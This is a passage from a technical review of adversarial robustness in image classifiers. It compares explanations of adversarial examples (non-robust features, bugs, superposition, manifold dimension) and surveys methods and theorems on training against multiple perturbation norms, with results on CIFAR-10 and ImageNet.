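Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

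The new network never saw a correctly labelled dog, except when a random target happened to match. It must have learned to recognise dogs from something that the perturbations added and that clean pictures of dogs also contain. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations carry real, predictive features of the data. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. The group tested this explanation on five architectures and found that the better an architecture learned from the fixed-target set, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

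The perturbations might also have added faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%, in the random version. They are less likely to explain the fixed version, where they would have to outweigh the original picture's much stronger robust features, which all point to the wrong class.

In adversarial training, an attacked picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" even though it now carries some of the non-robust features of a dog. The label conflicts with those features, so the network learns not to rely on them. If people would still call the picture a cat, the copied label is correct, and the training works because of this conflict. Dong and colleagues, however, treat the same label as partly wrong.

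### What this implies for unseen attacks

Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations are permitted, so a feature can be robust against one attack and non-robust against another. Suppose, unrealistically, that the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Feature A is four times a single value. Feature B is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by 0.072 or −0.072. Both features then have a variance of about 1. Suppose also that both have a correlation of 0.3 with the label.

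An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower a weighted sum by the budget times the total of the absolute weights. An $\ell_1$ attacker can lower it by the budget times the largest weight. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the correlations become:

| Feature | Clean | After $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8/255 | After $\ell_1$ attack, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one value) | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| B (all values) | 0.30 | −6.7 | 0.29 |

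Training against the $\ell_\infty$ attack penalizes a network for relying on B but not for relying on A, which an $\ell_1$ attacker can reverse. Training against a threat model removes only the features that are brittle under it. This fits the finding that robustness to sparse changes and robustness to spread-out changes only partly carry over to each other.

Ilyas and colleagues also work out a case in which two classes have normal distributions with opposite means and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget. If the data have variance $s$ in some direction, adversarial training behaves as though the variance were

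$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. Take one direction with class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another with means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both predict the class equally well, but a perturbation of 0.2 is enough to swap the class means in the second. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, so ordinary training gives weights of 1 and 10. With $\lambda = 10$, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights fall to 0.84 and 0.73. The network no longer relies mainly on the fragile direction. What it has learned is a mixture of the data's own geometry and the $\ell_2$ norm, and training with another norm would mix in a different geometry.

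*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result for a small two-layer network, where adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. The proof assumes data built from exactly these two kinds of feature, so it doesn't show that photographs contain them.

The account is harder to test on unseen attacks than on the attack used in training, because nobody can list the features of a real network and check which ones still predict the label after an elastic warp. When a model fails against a new attack, one can always say that it must have relied on features brittle under that attack.

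### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't carry useful features. He attacked a ResNet-18 while also requiring ten other ResNet-18s, trained from different random starting points, to keep giving the correct answer. The attack minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

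where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ the other networks. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it fooled $f$ on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images but fooled a newly trained network on only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD fooled them on 99.6% and 52.1%.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The second column of figures below is the accuracy when the shifted labels count as correct, which shows how much the network relied on the visible content.

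| Attack used to make the training set | Clean images, true labels (%) | Clean images, shifted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With his attack, the network learned almost nothing about the true classes. He concludes that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that ordinary PGD tends to find the kind that carries features.

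He also built a problem whose data have no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one epoch, but once it fitted 99.9% of them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting wrong labels made this network fragile, but those labels were already in the clean data and did not come from an attack.

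He also objects that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, so we learn nothing about the data from their existence. For any robust feature, we can invent a second one that has the same value on every image in the data but a different value on images very close to them. This second feature counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition is looser than what they have in mind. They rely on the experiment instead, because a new network could not learn to classify clean images from an invented feature like this.

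They reply to the rest that they never claimed every adversarial example comes from useful features. If some do, fixing the bugs in a network won't remove the problem. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify normal images, which supports their link between transfer and shared features. This seems right, but their claim that networks trained on the fixed-target set follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones is less secure. Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ results support it (33.2% against 27.3%), but with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the networks followed the visible features more (40.4% against 23.7%).

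### How many adversarial examples use features

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. For every successful attack on a network, they ran the clean and attacked images through four other networks with the same design but different random starting points. They divided the change in these four networks' average prediction by the typical difference in prediction between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the prediction about as much as replacing the image with a clean one from the other class would. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of the original network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.10.

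| $\ell_\infty$ perturbation | Standard network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

Bugs need smaller perturbations than features do, so they dominate weak attacks. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every attack on the standard network uses shared features. For the adversarially trained network, more than a third of the successful attacks at that budget are bugs, and the feature account doesn't cover those. (The cut-off of 0.10 is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum.)

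They also measured the smallest perturbation that moves the shared features. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised it from 0.013 to 0.051 in $\ell_\infty$ and from 0.38 to 1.61 in $\ell_2$, about a fourfold increase in both. On SVHN it roughly doubled in $\ell_\infty$ but rose by only about 60% in $\ell_2$. So the features that remain after adversarial training seem to be harder to move in both norms, which agrees with the fairly good transfer between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ that Kang and colleagues found. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but left the features as easy to move as before.

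How well a new network learns from adversarial perturbations also depends on the type of attack. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, studied universal perturbations, each of which pushes many different images towards the same class. They ran the random-target experiment on a ten-class version of ImageNet. A new network reached 74.5% accuracy on clean images after learning from ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% after learning from universal ones. Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, to 57.4% for eight images and 21.8% for 32.

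Universal perturbations also transfer less well between networks, but they look more meaningful. When magnified, they show shapes like birds and dogs' heads, while ordinary perturbations look like noise. So attacks differ in how much they depend on hidden predictive features, even when they use the same norm and optimiser. A defence that removes such features should help more against some attacks than others.

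### Whether these are features of the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides learning from labels. They built training sets that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised network. They then trained networks on these sets using contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion modelling (removing noise). To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal features and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with a network trained on the original images.

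On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust sets scored 0.645 with supervised learning but 0.141 with a diffusion model, while the robust sets scored 0.880 and 0.861. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures that had learned from labels, but poorly between models trained with different learning methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method, like the meaningless marks that an attacker can plant in training data to control a classifier.

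This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without refuting it. They said only that the features predict labels, and a feature can predict labels without helping a network fill in a missing patch. But if the learning method determines which brittle features a network picks up, the data is not the only cause.

Tests of classifiers trained on "robust" datasets also found limited robustness. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing only the features of an adversarially trained network. For each image, they altered an unrelated picture until that network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave a fairly robust classifier, so they argued that vulnerability is a property of the dataset. Li and colleagues tested such a classifier with AutoAttack at 4/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 12.37%. Crawford and colleagues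 got 42.2% at 3/255, far above the 3.7% of a standard network, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that robust features aren't enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs by their measure. They think the new network learned non-robust features again from images that were supposed to contain none. A dataset doesn't determine which features a network computes from it, so filtering the data can't replace adversarial training.

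People can also recognize some of these features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averaged the perturbations that 270 networks produced for the same image. A perturbation from one network looks like noise, but the averages showed outlines such as a shark or a frog. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. Most of these shapes were negatives of the object in the original image, which reduce its contrast. On its own, the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline cut average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while the background part left it above 60%. Attacks therefore work partly by weakening ordinary visual evidence by an amount too small for a person to notice.

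*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment that doesn't rely on robust and non-robust features. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet. The attack moves cat images off one side of the sheet and guacamole images off the other, and the new network learns a boundary that separates the two shifted groups. Unperturbed cat images can then fall on the "cat" side of this boundary, even though every cat image in the training set had the label "guacamole".

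### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer with 1,000 neurons can represent far more than 1,000 features because each feature is a combination of neurons. This works when few features are active at once. The combinations can't all be at right angles, so every active feature slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can use this. If the feature for "dog" overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, raising each of those by 0.05 raises "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, without adding any dog-like pattern to the image. On ordinary images, the overlaps mostly cancel or stay below a threshold that the network has learned. An attacker can make them add up instead, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

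On another view, a network can be vulnerable without any feature that is both predictive and brittle, because it stores features in superposition, where they overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found in toy models and vision transformers that correlations and sparsity in the data shape how features overlap, and that these overlaps make the weak points predictable. Networks trained on similar data might then share weak points, which would be another explanation for why attacks transfer between them. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and allows that other causes may dominate in networks with spare capacity.

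The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, and that number fell under adversarial training. The survey is more cautious about large networks, where the evidence consists of correlations between attacks and overlaps measured at the output. Nobody has recovered the intermediate features in these networks and shown that the attack works through them.

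### Adversarial feature overfitting

In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) link reliance on non-robust features to a shortage of data. Robust learning needs many examples, and in a small sample some non-robust features will look more reliable than they are. The network then fits a distribution of features that differs from the real one. They call this adversarial feature overfitting.

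The model has one robust feature $x_1$, with mean $y$ and a small variance $\sigma_A^2$, and $d$ non-robust features with mean $\eta y$ and a much larger variance $\sigma_B^2$, where $\eta$ is small. In the training sample, $c$ of the non-robust features happen to look exactly like the robust one. A linear classifier adds up the features with positive weights that sum to 1. It gives the same weight $a$ to $x_1$ and the $c$ misleading features, because they look the same in that sample, and a weight $b$ to each of the other $d-c$.

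In the sample, setting $b = 0$ minimises the variance of the classifier's output, and adversarial training pushes $b$ towards zero. In the real distribution the misleading features are as noisy as the rest. If we neglect $\sigma_A$, the variance is

$$\sigma_B^2\left[c\,a^2 + (d-c)\,b^2\right]$$

Minimising this subject to $(c+1)a + (d-c)b = 1$ gives

$$b = \frac{c}{cd + 2c + 1}$$

With $d = 100$ and $c = 10$, the best $b$ is about 0.0098, so the 90 weak features together should get 88% of the weight. Training until $b = 0$ overshoots this optimum and makes the real variance 8.4 times as large.

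This optimum is based only on variance, but robustness also depends on the classifier's average output for the correct class. With $\eta = 0.1$, that average is 0.18 for $b = 0$ and 0.11 for the "optimal" $b$. Because the weights sum to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers either average by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the optimal $b$ gives fewer errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, its average is below zero and it is wrong on more than half of the inputs, while $b = 0$ is still right on more than half. The weak features are non-robust, in the sense used by Ilyas and colleagues, only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.1. So the model shows how a small sample can distort the weights, but it doesn't show that features an attacker can reverse should keep their weights.

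The proposed remedy keeps the network from becoming too certain about any one set of features. It finds an adversarial perturbation $\delta$, extends it by a factor $\gamma$ to a point called the adversarial vertex, and trains on a random point between the clean image and the vertex:

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\,x + (1-\alpha)(x + \gamma\delta), \qquad \hat{y} = \alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

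Here $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\phi(y,\lambda)$ is a soft label that gives $\lambda$ to the true class and splits the rest equally among the other classes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\gamma = 2$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. The label therefore gives the true class a weight of 1 at the clean image, 0.55 at the ordinary adversarial example halfway along, and 0.1 at the vertex, where all ten classes are weighted equally. CCAT also lowers confidence with distance, but much faster, reaching an even split by the edge of the budget. Neither method estimates the true label of the perturbed image.

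The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) test runs PGD with a loss that compares the network's raw outputs for different classes. Label smoothing here assigns 0.8 to the true class at every point.

| Test | Standard adversarial training (%) | With label smoothing (%) | Vertex mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.88 | 87.28 | 93.24 |
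| FGSM | 62.68 | 66.09 | 78.25 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.34 | 50.87 | 58.23 |
| CW, 20 steps | 47.35 | 50.60 | 53.63 |

Vertex mixup's gain over standard training shrinks from almost 16 points under the weakest attack to 12 under PGD and 6 under CW. Its gain over plain label smoothing is only 3 points under CW. The CW attack allows the same perturbations as PGD and differs only in its loss, so the method loses about half its benefit even without a new type of attack. Lee and colleagues suspect that interpolating between data points fits the network tightly to the features in its training data, and they warn that the method may not withstand other types of attack.

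Combining the method with Feature Scatter, which generates more varied adversarial examples, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 82.31% under PGD and 71.88% under CW. Accuracy under CW fell to 69.50% when the attack ran for 100 steps. On CIFAR-100, the combined model did slightly better under FGSM than on clean images (78.92% against 78.62%), so the FGSM perturbations helped the network on average. High scores against attacks this weak are poor evidence of robustness, and the paper's main tests don't include AutoAttack.

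### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, instead of individual features. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as every possible image to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and change the pixels to raise that probability until it passes 0.9.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ along the samples' principal directions:

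$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is 2. If the second direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, the ratio is about 1.2. Photographs from one CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10. The images that an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy confidently labels as cats have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. Most of these images look like noise. On ImageNet, the ratio is about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 for the images a standard ResNet-50 confidently assigns to a class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension.

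A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to every point. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 20$, the first term alone is 509, about the same as the squared distance between two random images. At full dimension, the squared distance drops to about 50. That is still a distance of 7, fourteen times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so the toy model explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

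Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random images were farther from those sets. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. The ratios averaged about 250 in the most robust networks. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from these sets looked like the right animal.

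Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain this. If a network merely ignored a feature, changing that feature by any amount would not change the network's answer, so its set would extend in that feature's direction instead of shrinking. But the evidence is a correlation, because the researchers did not reduce the dimension directly to see whether robustness followed. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly. Their sampled sets therefore contain unusually convincing images, which may explain part of the drop in dimension.

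The dimension of the set doesn't depend on any norm, so if it were the main cause of vulnerability, lowering it should help against many kinds of attack at once. Kang and colleagues' results fit poorly with that prediction, since increasing the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4 to 32 raised robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks but lowered robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks. Salvatore and colleagues found the link between dimension and robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Testing the 18 CIFAR-10 networks against $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks would show whether dimension predicts robustness to attacks the networks never trained on.

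## The view that robustness to different attacks conflicts

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh argue that the task itself can force a classifier to trade robustness to one attack for robustness to another. Two attacks may destroy different features, so that a classifier can resist one only by relying on features the other destroys. No training method could then make a single classifier robust to both.

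### One strong feature and many weak ones

They prove this for an artificial problem with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which equals $y$ with a high probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, which follow normal distributions with a slight lean towards the right class:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

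A single weak feature barely predicts the label $y$, but the sum of all $d$ weak features predicts it well because their noise largely cancels. If $d=400$ and $\alpha=2$, then $\eta=0.1$, and the sum has a mean of $40y$ and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. With $p_0=0.977$, the sign of $x_0$ is right equally often.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.2$ can lower the strong feature $x_0$ only from 1 to 0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged. The same attacker can lower all 400 weak features at once, which reduces their sum by 400 × 0.2 = 80 and moves the mean of that sum from 40 to −40. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can use all of it to change $x_0$ from 1 to −1, but can lower the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

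| Classifier | Clean (% correct) | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.2 | $\ell_1$ attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.1 |

According to the first theorem, with these budgets any classifier has an error of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, no matter how it combines the features. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every weak feature of a class +1 input by −0.2, which gives an input with the strong feature of class +1 and the weak features of class −1. The $\ell_1$ attacker can produce the same combination by flipping the strong feature of a class −1 input. The two kinds of attacked input have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels.

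Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier outputs +1 on these inputs, and $b$ the probability that it outputs +1 on the reverse combination. Its accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+a-b)$ under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and $\tfrac12(1+b-a)$ under the $\ell_1$ attack. These add to 1, so no classifier has a higher average accuracy across the two attacks than one that ignores the input. The $\ell_1$ attacker's change also has an $\ell_2$ size of 2, so the same argument works for an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

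Robustness to small rotations and shifts conflicts with robustness to $\ell_\infty$ noise in nearly the same way. In the second theorem, the features lie on a grid, like pixels, and a spatial attacker can move $x_0$ to any of $N$ positions. Here $x_0$ varies around $y$ instead of always being 1 or −1. A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring all $N$ positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but $\ell_\infty$ noise then defeats it. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ resists the noise but fails when the attacker hides $x_0$ among the weak features. Any single classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. With at least 200 weak features, $\alpha=2$ and shifts of up to three pixels, which give $N=49$, one classifier has less than 10% error against the noise and another has less than 10% against the shifts, but Tramèr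 and Boneh estimate that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

### How far the theorems reach

The first theorem holds only when the budgets are large enough to reverse each group of features completely. Tramèr and Boneh show that the impossibility disappears with a slightly smaller $\ell_\infty$ budget. In the example with 400 weak features, suppose that budget falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and the $\ell_1$ budget rises from 2 to 3. A classifier can add up the weak features with a weight of 0.1 each, add 3 if $x_0$ is positive or subtract 3 if it is negative, and answer with the sign of the total. For class +1, the weak part has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can lower it by 6, which leaves an average total of 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. The $\ell_1$ attacker can turn +3 into −3, but pushing $x_0$ further has no effect, so the average total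 is again about 1. The classifier withstands both attacks on roughly 65% of inputs.

The theorem also treats the inherited label as correct. Since the two kinds of attacked input look alike but have opposite labels, at least one of those labels has a true probability of at most ½. In the original example, suppose the attacked weak features add up to −40 and the strong feature is still 1. The weak features favour class −1 by odds of about 3,000 to 1, and the strong feature favours class +1 by about 43 to 1, so the inherited label, +1, has a true probability of about 1.4%. If we scored predictions against the true label distribution of the perturbed input, as Pang and colleagues propose, the conflict would disappear.

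This limits what the theorem implies about photographs. If people still classify a picture correctly after either attack, then a classifier that resists both attacks exists, and the pictures don't force a conflict at those budgets. Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that they do, but suggest that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties of the artificial problem. The features that networks tend to learn could then conflict, even if better features would avoid this.

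### What training against several attacks costs

Tramèr and Boneh tested for a conflict by training networks against several attacks at once. Their "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the version with the highest loss. Their "average" strategy trains on all the attacked versions. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000/255 (about 7.8) in $\ell_1$.

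| Trained against | Clean (%) | $\ell_\infty$ (%) | $\ell_1$ (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If robustness to the two attacks did not conflict, one network could match both specialists, and its union robustness could reach 66.2%, the lower of the specialists' scores. The max strategy fell 5.1 points short of that maximum. When rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels replaced the $\ell_1$ attack, it reached 65.7%, out of a possible 71.0%.

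Results on MNIST were much worse. Specialists reached 91.1% against $\ell_\infty$, 78.5% against $\ell_1$ and 71.8% against $\ell_2$, but union robustness was only 52.4% with the max strategy and 49.9% with the average strategy. This was partly because the training attacks failed. MNIST images are mostly black, and the networks learned filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3, the $\ell_\infty$ budget. A larger change to a black pixel gets past the filter, but the filter's gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD doesn't find the change. The $\ell_\infty$ specialist scored 78.1% under $\ell_2$ PGD but 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters, because the training attacks missed the same weakness.

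On CIFAR-10, several details suggest that the images don't make the whole gap unavoidable either. The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% training accuracy, which Tramèr and Boneh take as a sign that they memorised more. If that figure includes attacked images, a single network resisted both attacks on every training image, so the gap may come from too little training data. The figures for the max strategy also imply that the network classified 61.1% of test images correctly under both attacks and 32.9% under neither. Only 6% were classified correctly under one attack but not the other, whereas in the artificial problem any gain against one attack brings an equal loss against the other.

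In the spatial experiment, rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple program could check for these pixels, send images that have them to the model trained only on spatial attacks, and send the rest to the model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This would match the two models' average accuracy, but training one model on both attacks did not. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that this gap may reflect a limit of adversarial training.

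### Better training against a union of norms

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) attributes part of the loss in robustness to the search for perturbations. The max and average strategies run each attack separately, so no attack uses the additional perturbations that the other budgets allow. Multi steepest descent (MSD) instead runs a single attack. At each step it tries an $\ell_\infty$ move, an $\ell_2$ move and an $\ell_1$ move, projects each result back into its own budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

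With CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 12 in $\ell_1$, MSD reached 47.0% union robustness, compared with 40.6% for the average strategy and 34.9% for the max strategy. The model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks reached 50.7% on those attacks, so MSD was less than four points below the ceiling. On Tramèr and Boneh's two CIFAR-10 budgets, MSD reached 63.2% and their method reached 61.1%. That comparison used attacks without multiple random restarts, and Maini and colleagues found that such restarts lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

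MSD's advantage over the max strategy may have come mostly from tuning. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, retrained a ResNet-18 with each method and kept the most robust checkpoint. The max strategy reached 44.0%, MSD reached 43.9%, and the $\ell_\infty$ specialist reached 48.1%. MSD still needs less computation, at about twice that of ordinary adversarial training compared with three times for the max strategy, and Maini and colleagues found it much easier to tune.

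Croce and Hein also show that some norms hardly conflict at all. If a linear classifier withstands every perturbation in two sets, it also withstands any weighted average of a perturbation from one set and a perturbation from the other. With budgets $\varepsilon_1$ in $\ell_1$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$ in $\ell_\infty$, these averages include every $\ell_2$ perturbation up to a size of about

$$\varepsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

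For $\varepsilon_1=12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty=8/255$, this gives an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.61, more than the usual budget of 0.5. The two original sets alone contain every $\ell_2$ perturbation only up to size 0.22. Neural networks aren't linear, but the prediction held up well. A ResNet-18 trained only on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored 66.4% against $\ell_2$ attacks, compared with 68.7% for one trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks. When Croce and Hein trained with the max strategy on all three norms, the $\ell_2$ attack almost never produced the highest loss.

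Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), therefore uses only these two attacks. It picks one for each batch of images, more often the one with the higher recent error. This takes about as much computation as training against a single norm, so it can also fine-tune large networks. Three epochs of this fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the union robustness of a large $\ell_\infty$-trained network from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its $\ell_1$ accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its $\ell_2$ accuracy from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell by 11.3 points to 54.3%.

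The next table compares union robustness with a ceiling, the lowest specialist score. The specialists come from the same study, except that the ceiling for Maini and colleagues' network uses Tramèr and Boneh's specialists. The last two rows come from fine-tuning for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one epoch on ImageNet.

| Network and attacks | Union (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
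| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10, two norms | 61.1 | 66.2 | 5.1 |
| Maini and colleagues, same budgets | 63.2 | 66.2 | 3.0 |
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, three norms | 44.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10, large network, three norms | 51.2 | 65.6 | 14.4 |
| Croce and Hein, ImageNet, small transformer, three norms | 26.7 | 33.9 | 7.2 |

These gaps are an uncertain measure of the conflict. Better specialists would widen them, and longer fine-tuning would probably narrow the last two, since more epochs steadily improved union robustness in Croce and Hein's tests on a smaller network. Still, most of the large network's weakness against $\ell_1$ came from never having trained against it. Fine-tuning on $\ell_1$ alone raised its $\ell_1$ accuracy by 62 points, to 70.2%, and training on both norms raised it by about 50. A conflict between the norms explains at most the remaining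 12 points.

### The newest results

Several later methods build on this work, including RAMP (Robust Method against Multiple Perturbations), by Jiang and Singh. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to RAMP's training framework and reports the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at two sets of budgets. Union figures are not always comparable across papers, because *Generalist++* (2025), which uses RAMP as a baseline, defines union robustness as the average of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ accuracies. This average can hide a weakness against one of the two attack types.

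Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid the conflict by using different parameters for different inputs. They train one network against $\ell_1$ attacks and another against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then find a curve of parameter settings between the two along which the network stays robust. Networks from different points on the curve supply "experts" for a few layers, and a router picks an expert for each input. On CIFAR-100, union robustness was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was 39.65%, compared with 35.84%.

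However, an attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang designed an $\ell_\infty$ attack that steers an image to the $\ell_1$ expert and makes that expert misclassify it. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on the ImageNet subset. If these figures describe the whole network at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, its true union robustness can't exceed them, and on CIFAR-100 it would be below the score reported for MSD. Admitting more specialised experts raised ordinary $\ell_\infty$ accuracy on the ImageNet subset from 41.96% to 47.53% but lowered accuracy under the targeted attack to 15.67%, so a network can score higher on standard tests while becoming easier to break.

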